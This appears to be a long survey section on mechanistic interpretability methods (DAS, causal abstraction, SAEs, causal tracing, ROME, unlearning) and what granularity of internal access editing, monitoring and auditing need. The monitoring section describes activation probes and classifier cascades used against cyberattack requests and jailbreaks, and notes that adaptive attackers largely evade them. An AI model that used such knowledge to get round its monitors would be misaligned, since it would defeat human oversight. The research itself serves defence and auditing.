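Measuring how often an intervention works for the wrong reason requires a model in which the answer is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. Liu and Chen then trained DAS on a task about "he" and "she". When the pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the pathways. The distance between the patched activation and ordinary ones did not indicate which successes used the pathways.

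In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of DAS on subject-verb agreement, after the researchers barred it from using the main directions. These figures are more reassuring than Tanyel and Ayvaz's, but the two studies looked for different things. Liu and Chen's detector examines MLP neurons at the final position, and an effect that works through attention need not push any of them out of range. The detector also has trouble with pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

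*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against relying on patching success. The researchers looked for a feature that a competent English model should not have, one that makes the verb plural when the subject is female, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B distinguishes male from female subjects and singular from plural verbs, and a trained mapping could link the two. Copying the feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then favoured plural verbs. Neither the gender direction nor the verb-number direction has to be disconnected or dormant, so the geometric defence by Wu and colleagues doesn't cover this case.

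The same method found a "carry the one" feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers had considered a plausible step in adding two-digit numbers. Patching it changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as expected if the model lost the carry. But removing the feature's two dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them, though other parts might have compensated for the loss. The mappings were also slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS normally uses. Rotations aligned these features much less well, although Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce such features under stricter conditions.

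Both sides of the original dispute can accept this mathematics and still disagree about whether an effect that a patch can produce is part of the mechanism. A successful patch may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. A claim about how the model normally computes its answer needs more support, such as evidence that earlier components write the direction and later ones read it. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence for the residual stream. Researchers can also choose directions without optimizing for the effect of patching them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for subspaces that vary as independently as possible, and only then tests them by patching.

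### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Even without trained directions, finer units can support several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

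They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A circuit might compute "A or B, but not both" under one interpretation and "A without B, or B without A" under another. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 circuit-interpretation pairs.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for two algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons, including matches for both algorithms. In every match, changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons, so the search did not single out one explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that such agreement does not by itself establish where a network represents each variable.

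Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These counts exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

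These counts depend on the set-up. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it rules out few candidates. A circuit also only had to reproduce the final answer, and the researchers allowed any logic gate that fitted a neuron's activations. A language model's behaviour on varied text rules out many more candidates. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The interchangeable circuits in Pythia suggest that language models have this problem too.

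Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, with a justification for anything it leaves out, but they do not show that this would leave only one. Testing on more varied inputs, and on interventions the search did not use, would at least rule out some candidates.

### When the mapping does the work

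Matching an algorithm to a network in this way is called causal abstraction. The researcher needs an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation vector so that separate coordinates correspond to the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable, the researcher applies the map, replaces the relevant coordinates with those from another prompt, and reverses the map. DAS uses a rotation as its map, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, and a model might store information nonlinearly.

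Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce any given output.
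- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each input produces unique activations, so an unlimited map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

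This also happens in practice, even in networks that break the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names in the Mary and John task. With a map made from an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm correctly predicted every answer given by patched versions of untrained Pythia models with random weights. It also matched two small trained models that cannot do the task, though less accurately.

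Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in Pythia-410M only after the model had learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, which is some reason to prefer linear maps for now. But the gender and number example shows that linear maps can also create spurious features.

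Testing the map on new material helps more. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the non-linear map failed. Such a test rules out maps that have memorised their training examples, but more than one algorithm may still pass. A researcher can also apply the same map to an untrained copy of the model. If it works equally well there, its success is not evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

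### Errors from trained dictionaries

SAEs aren't trained to find directions that affect the model's answer, so they avoid the incentive that inflates DAS results. But they have other problems, such as failing to reconstruct part of each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A circuit can therefore include every relevant SAE feature and still omit part of what the model uses.

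The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that a small dictionary had one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one mainly for digits and one mainly for letters. This is called feature splitting. Neither dictionary is obviously wrong, so a count of the features in a circuit means little without the size of the dictionary.

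Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but failed on some of those words. For instance, a feature for "starts with S" did not respond to "short" because a feature for that word encoded its first letter instead.

The training objective encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the rest of the word. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum needs a strength of 1.41 and reconstructs the activation equally well. SAE training penalizes the number or total strength of active features, so it favors the single feature. A researcher who ablates the "starts with S" feature would then find no effect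 on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the model handles its first letter differently.

Retraining an SAE can also change the features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Some of the others may still be useful descriptions, but we cannot treat one SAE's features as the list of concepts the model uses.

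### Decomposing the weights

An SAE finds patterns in activations, which may reflect the data as much as the model's computation. Researchers at Apollo Research and later Goodfire have therefore tried to divide the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write all of a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Training adjusts the pieces $P_c$ toward three goals: the pieces should together reproduce the original weights, a few should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be simple. A piece can include weights from several layers, so its boundaries need not follow heads or neurons. In a toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method recovered five pieces, one for each feature.

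Every piece is as large as the whole network, so a hundred pieces take up about a hundred times as much memory as the network's weights. The results also depend heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They use much smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix, and during training they randomly weaken the pieces that the network does not need for a given input.

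Researchers using a later version of this approach found that previous-token attention can span several heads in a model about half the size of GPT-2 small. The pieces still depend on a training objective that defines what counts as simple, so the method replaces the architecture's units with ones based on another assumption about what units should look like. Its advantage is that researchers can test the pieces directly by removing them from the weights.

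### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the model to suit the units. They trained language models while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

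The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that could perform each of 20 simple tasks with Python code. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task used two MLP neurons, one to detect a quotation mark and the other to distinguish single from double. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the mark's type from the second neuron's output.

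A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary model solves the task in the same way.

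### Does each question have its own level?

One response to these difficulties is to choose a level that suits the question instead of looking for the correct units. Patching layers can show when information about a name reaches the end of a sentence. Explaining why the model copies "Mary" requires examining heads and their queries, and explaining how it adds 18 and 4 requires examining groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues note that philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing if they serve different purposes or simplify it differently. The 45,543 explanations in their paper are a harder case because they all address the same behaviour at the same level.

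Results at different levels can disagree even when researchers ask the same question. Patching the whole layer 8 MLP and patching a direction inside it lead to conflicting conclusions about whether the block helps to identify the right name. If researchers attributed every disagreement between levels to a difference in questions, no result could show that they had chosen the wrong units.

A researcher can test the choice by working out what an explanation at one level predicts at another. Someone who believes the MLP direction is real has to explain why patching the whole block doesn't weaken the right answer, and should be able to identify the signal that opposes it. McDougall and colleagues could do this for attention heads because they had worked out what the negative name mover 10.7 responds to and suppresses. Nobody has produced comparable evidence for an opposing signal in the layer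 8 MLP.

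## How fine must access be for editing, monitoring and auditing?

Many people want access to a model's internal values so they can correct a factual error, catch a dangerous request, or check that information has really been removed from it. They do not need a full account of the model's mechanisms, so finer access is worthwhile for them only if it improves the result.

### Locating a fact with windows of layers

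Causal tracing, a form of denoising, is an influential way to find where a model stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". In this altered run, they restored values saved from the first run, one at a time, and measured how much of the probability of the right answer, "Seattle", came back.

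Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token raised it by as much as 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. Patching the whole stream does not show which blocks supplied the information.

Meng and colleagues found generally negligible effects when they restored the output of one MLP block at a time, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks together. The effect at the subject's last token then peaked at 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17, while windows of attention blocks restored only 1.6 points there. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and conjectured that any one of these blocks could store a given fact.

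A window of ten blocks covers a fifth of the model. Even if a single block produced the entire effect, every window containing that block would show it, so this method cannot locate a fact more precisely than the width of the window.

Windows can also exaggerate the height of a peak. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL one at a time and summed the effects of neighbouring blocks. Restoring the same blocks together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those in the summed effects, for windows of three, five and ten layers respectively. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

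Some of this excess can come from measuring effects as probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the noisy run gives the right answer a probability of 8%, and that restoring each of three blocks multiplies the odds of that answer by 2.72. Restoring one block raises the probability to 19%, a gain of 11 points. Restoring all three raises it to 64%, a gain of 56 points, although the separate gains add up to only 33 points.

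However, windows typically gave peaks at least 20% higher across several output measures, so probability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang and Nanda suggest two other explanations. A restored window keeps the noise from re-entering through the blocks inside it, and several blocks may together do something that none does alone. They recommend patching single layers first and attributing a window's effect to the whole window.

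The type of corruption mattered even more. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Adding noise instead gave peaks two to five times as high. The windows therefore support a claim about a broad band of MLP blocks, and even that claim depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

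### Does the traced layer predict where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used their result to design ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a fact by altering the final projection $W$ of a single MLP block:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the vector of MLP activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject. ROME uses gradient descent to find $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. The matrix $C$ summarises how activations vary in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the block now returns the new output for this subject. For any other activation vector $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$.

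ROME therefore has to read values inside the MLP block, but the user does not need to know what any neuron does. The user still has to choose a layer, and causal tracing seemed a sensible guide.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME works better where the tracing effect is stronger. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and measured each fact's tracing effect at several layers, using windows of five layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse where the effect was stronger (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

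These percentages make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Because scores varied so little between facts at a given layer, there was little variation for tracing to predict.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing predicted no better when they edited five layers at once to match the tracing windows, so the poor prediction does not come simply from comparing a one-layer edit with a five-layer window.

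Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model accumulates over many others. Causal tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where an edit would change the answer.

### Do finer edits work better?

Layer-level edits often change too much. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, after which a model may also answer "Los Angeles" to unrelated questions about the Olympics. This may be because $k_*$ in ROME's formula represents the subject and not the question, so other questions about the Olympics can produce similar activations and retrieve the new output.

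The paper's own method, FiNE, edits individual neurons. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by its direct effect on the logit of the old answer, then changes only the output vectors of the highest-scoring neurons. ROME's update can change the output vector of every neuron in the block. The table gives results for GPT-J. Higher locality scores mean that the edit changed fewer of the model's other answers.

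| Method | What it edits | Edits that succeed | Locality (two measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons (KN) | Selected neurons | 18.1% | 80.2 and 80.6 |
| ROME | One MLP block | 99.2% | 37.4 and 33.1 |
| MEMIT | Several MLP blocks | 99.5% | 53.2 and 40.7 |
| FiNE | Selected neurons | 99.8% | 84.2 and 54.2 |

FiNE's advantage in locality is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of granularity, because FiNE also uses a different score to choose where to edit, computes the change differently, and does not edit the last few layers. The older neuron-level method, KN, usually fails to change the fact, which probably helps explain its high locality. FiNE also made GPT-J's text more repetitive, with a fluency score of 546, compared with 600 for ROME and 612 before editing.

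Choosing units differently can improve edits without making the units smaller. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited whole MLP blocks. To choose them, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an athlete's sport from the internal activations at each layer. They picked the blocks in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose fastest, on the theory that these blocks look up the sport.

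The researchers compared editing the lookup blocks with editing components chosen by their effect on the final answer, as in causal tracing, and kept the number of edited parameters the same. Edits to the lookup blocks held up better when the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions, or retrained it on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Edits to the other components were often no better than updating the whole model. Some of those edits also changed only MLP blocks, so the improvement came from choosing blocks by what they contribute to an intermediate step, not from dividing them more finely.

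*Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes information about particular people from models that handle images and text, also treats causal involvement and editable storage as separate properties. It uses causal tracing to study causal involvement and moves weights between models to help test editable storage.

### What do deployed monitors read?

Monitoring a deployed model usually relies on much coarser access. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one vector per token from the residual stream at a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro to classify the same text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since used what the team learned to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

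The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

Handling token positions was harder than choosing which internal value to read. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One standard probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens, while the researchers' MultiMax probe takes the highest score for each of several learned directions $v_h$:

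$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w \cdot x_j \qquad\qquad \text{MultiMax: } \sum_h \max_j\, v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and $y_j$ is the same vector after a small neural network has processed it. Suppose ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.005, which is easy to miss, but the maximum is still 5. MultiMax improved accuracy on long prompts without reading any finer values inside the model. None of the techniques did much to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

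Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes that read activations from one or more layers as the model writes. A probe screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model classifier. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a language model classifier on everything, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

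The probes alone were about as robust as small language models trained to classify the text, and combining the two worked better than using either alone, so access to activations helped beyond access to the text. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, but this comparison varied the number of layers, not the size of the units read. Both companies compared activations with text, so it remains unclear whether heads, neurons or SAE features would have worked better than whole-layer vectors.

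### Why one vector per position can be enough

One reason coarse access works for detection is that later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through the residual stream. Anything that will affect the answer must therefore be somewhere in the stream's vectors. A linear probe may not be able to read it, or may not cover the position where it appears, but finer access to earlier layers would not reveal anything the model is still using that is missing from the stream.

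Finer access can still make a signal easier to detect. A linear probe on an attention output applies the same weights to every head, because $w \cdot \sum_h h_i^{(h)} = \sum_h w \cdot h_i^{(h)}$, where $h_i^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$. A probe with separate weights for each head can detect two signals that cancel in the sum. Attention patterns can also contain information that the residual stream may not preserve, such as how much the model attended to a source document. Some hallucination detectors use attention patterns for this reason.

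*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that SAEs capture different features when trained on the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output of the same layer. This difference does not show that any one of these locations is best for detecting a given property.

Comparisons also need repeated training runs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) uses both SAE features and residual stream probes to detect whether a question can be answered, and it trains the probes on ten random samples of the data to see how much the probes vary. Kramár and colleagues likewise found large differences between probes that differed only in their random starting point. A small advantage for heads or SAE features in a single run could easily be due to chance.

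A probe can detect information without explaining how the model computes or uses it. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a study of a model trained on a board game, found that linear probes identified the colour of tiles more accurately in later layers. The probes did not reveal the distinct features in each layer, whereas SAEs showed structured patterns, such as features for corners and edges in the first layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues more generally that a successful probe supports only a coarse, correlational claim. For example, a probe might read "Mary" from the residual stream at the final "to" without revealing that earlier heads had steered attention away from "John".

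### Steering from many places

Steering changes activations while the model runs, so it could in principle benefit from knowing exactly which unit controls a behaviour. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, seemed to support this. It trains a probe on every attention head, picks the heads whose probes best distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, and shifts those heads' outputs in the truthful direction.

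Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated this in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Shifting the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked much better than shifting 16 random heads. They then used training to find the best change at each set of heads, instead of using the difference between average activations. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing random heads often worked just as well.

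Shifting the activations of a single head could be as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. This was true of five of 24 heads chosen at random, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original advantage of the heads selected by probe accuracy apparently came from using the same activations to select the heads and to compute the shift. Those heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may differ in some other way.

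The study covers one model and one behaviour, but it suggests that successful steering with whole heads, as with trained directions, is weak evidence of where the model normally produces a behaviour.

### What does an auditor need to see?

An auditor may want to know whether a model still has some knowledge that its developer tried to remove. Guo and colleagues tested edited models in several ways that correspond to different kinds of access:

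| Access | Test after editing an athlete's sport |
|---|---|
| Text only | Repeat the original prompt |
| Text only | Ask a multiple-choice question |
| Permission to retrain | Train on half of the edited facts, then test the other half |
| Activations | Use a probe to read the sport inside the model |

A model can pass the first test and fail the others. Edits to the lookup blocks best resisted the multiple-choice questions and retraining, and the probes showed that they also changed the internal information most consistently. Guo and colleagues also cite Patil and colleagues (2023), who recovered supposedly edited facts both by rephrasing the question and by reading the residual stream. Access to activations therefore gives an auditor another way to find hidden knowledge, but a persistent auditor with only text can sometimes find it too.

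These tests differ in much more than granularity. Retraining changes the model, while a probe needs labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for. The tests suggest that access to the residual stream is often fine enough to check whether known information remains, but they do not measure how much an auditor would gain from access to heads or neurons. Outside auditors of closed models may have a more basic problem if they get only text and cannot see any internal computations.

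Finer access matters more when the auditor wants to know what changed inside a model. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, propose a tool for such auditing and debugging. They changed single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs of learned features before and after. They still used causal tracing with windows of ten layers to choose which MLP blocks to edit.

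In the detailed comparison, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph at first counted as newly active across 500 edits. The researchers then discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about unedited facts, which left 14.0%. An auditor who compared only the two graphs could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the edit.

Some of the selected features affected the answer. When Friedman and Song activated the top 5% of the new features together in the unedited model, the logit of the new answer rose by 10.0 relative to the average over the vocabulary. Activating the same number of features chosen by overall influence raised it by only 5.9. But the two selections were about equally effective at suppressing the old answer. Single features rarely changed the answer much.

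The auditor's tools may also become less reliable where the model has changed. Friedman and Song used transcoders trained on the original model so that they could match features across the two graphs. The score for how well the transcoders accounted for the model's computation typically fell by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly changed on prompts about other facts. Training the transcoders further on general text from the edited model did not fix this. Friedman and Song knew which fact they had edited and could choose comparison prompts to suit it, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown change would first have to find prompts that reveal it.
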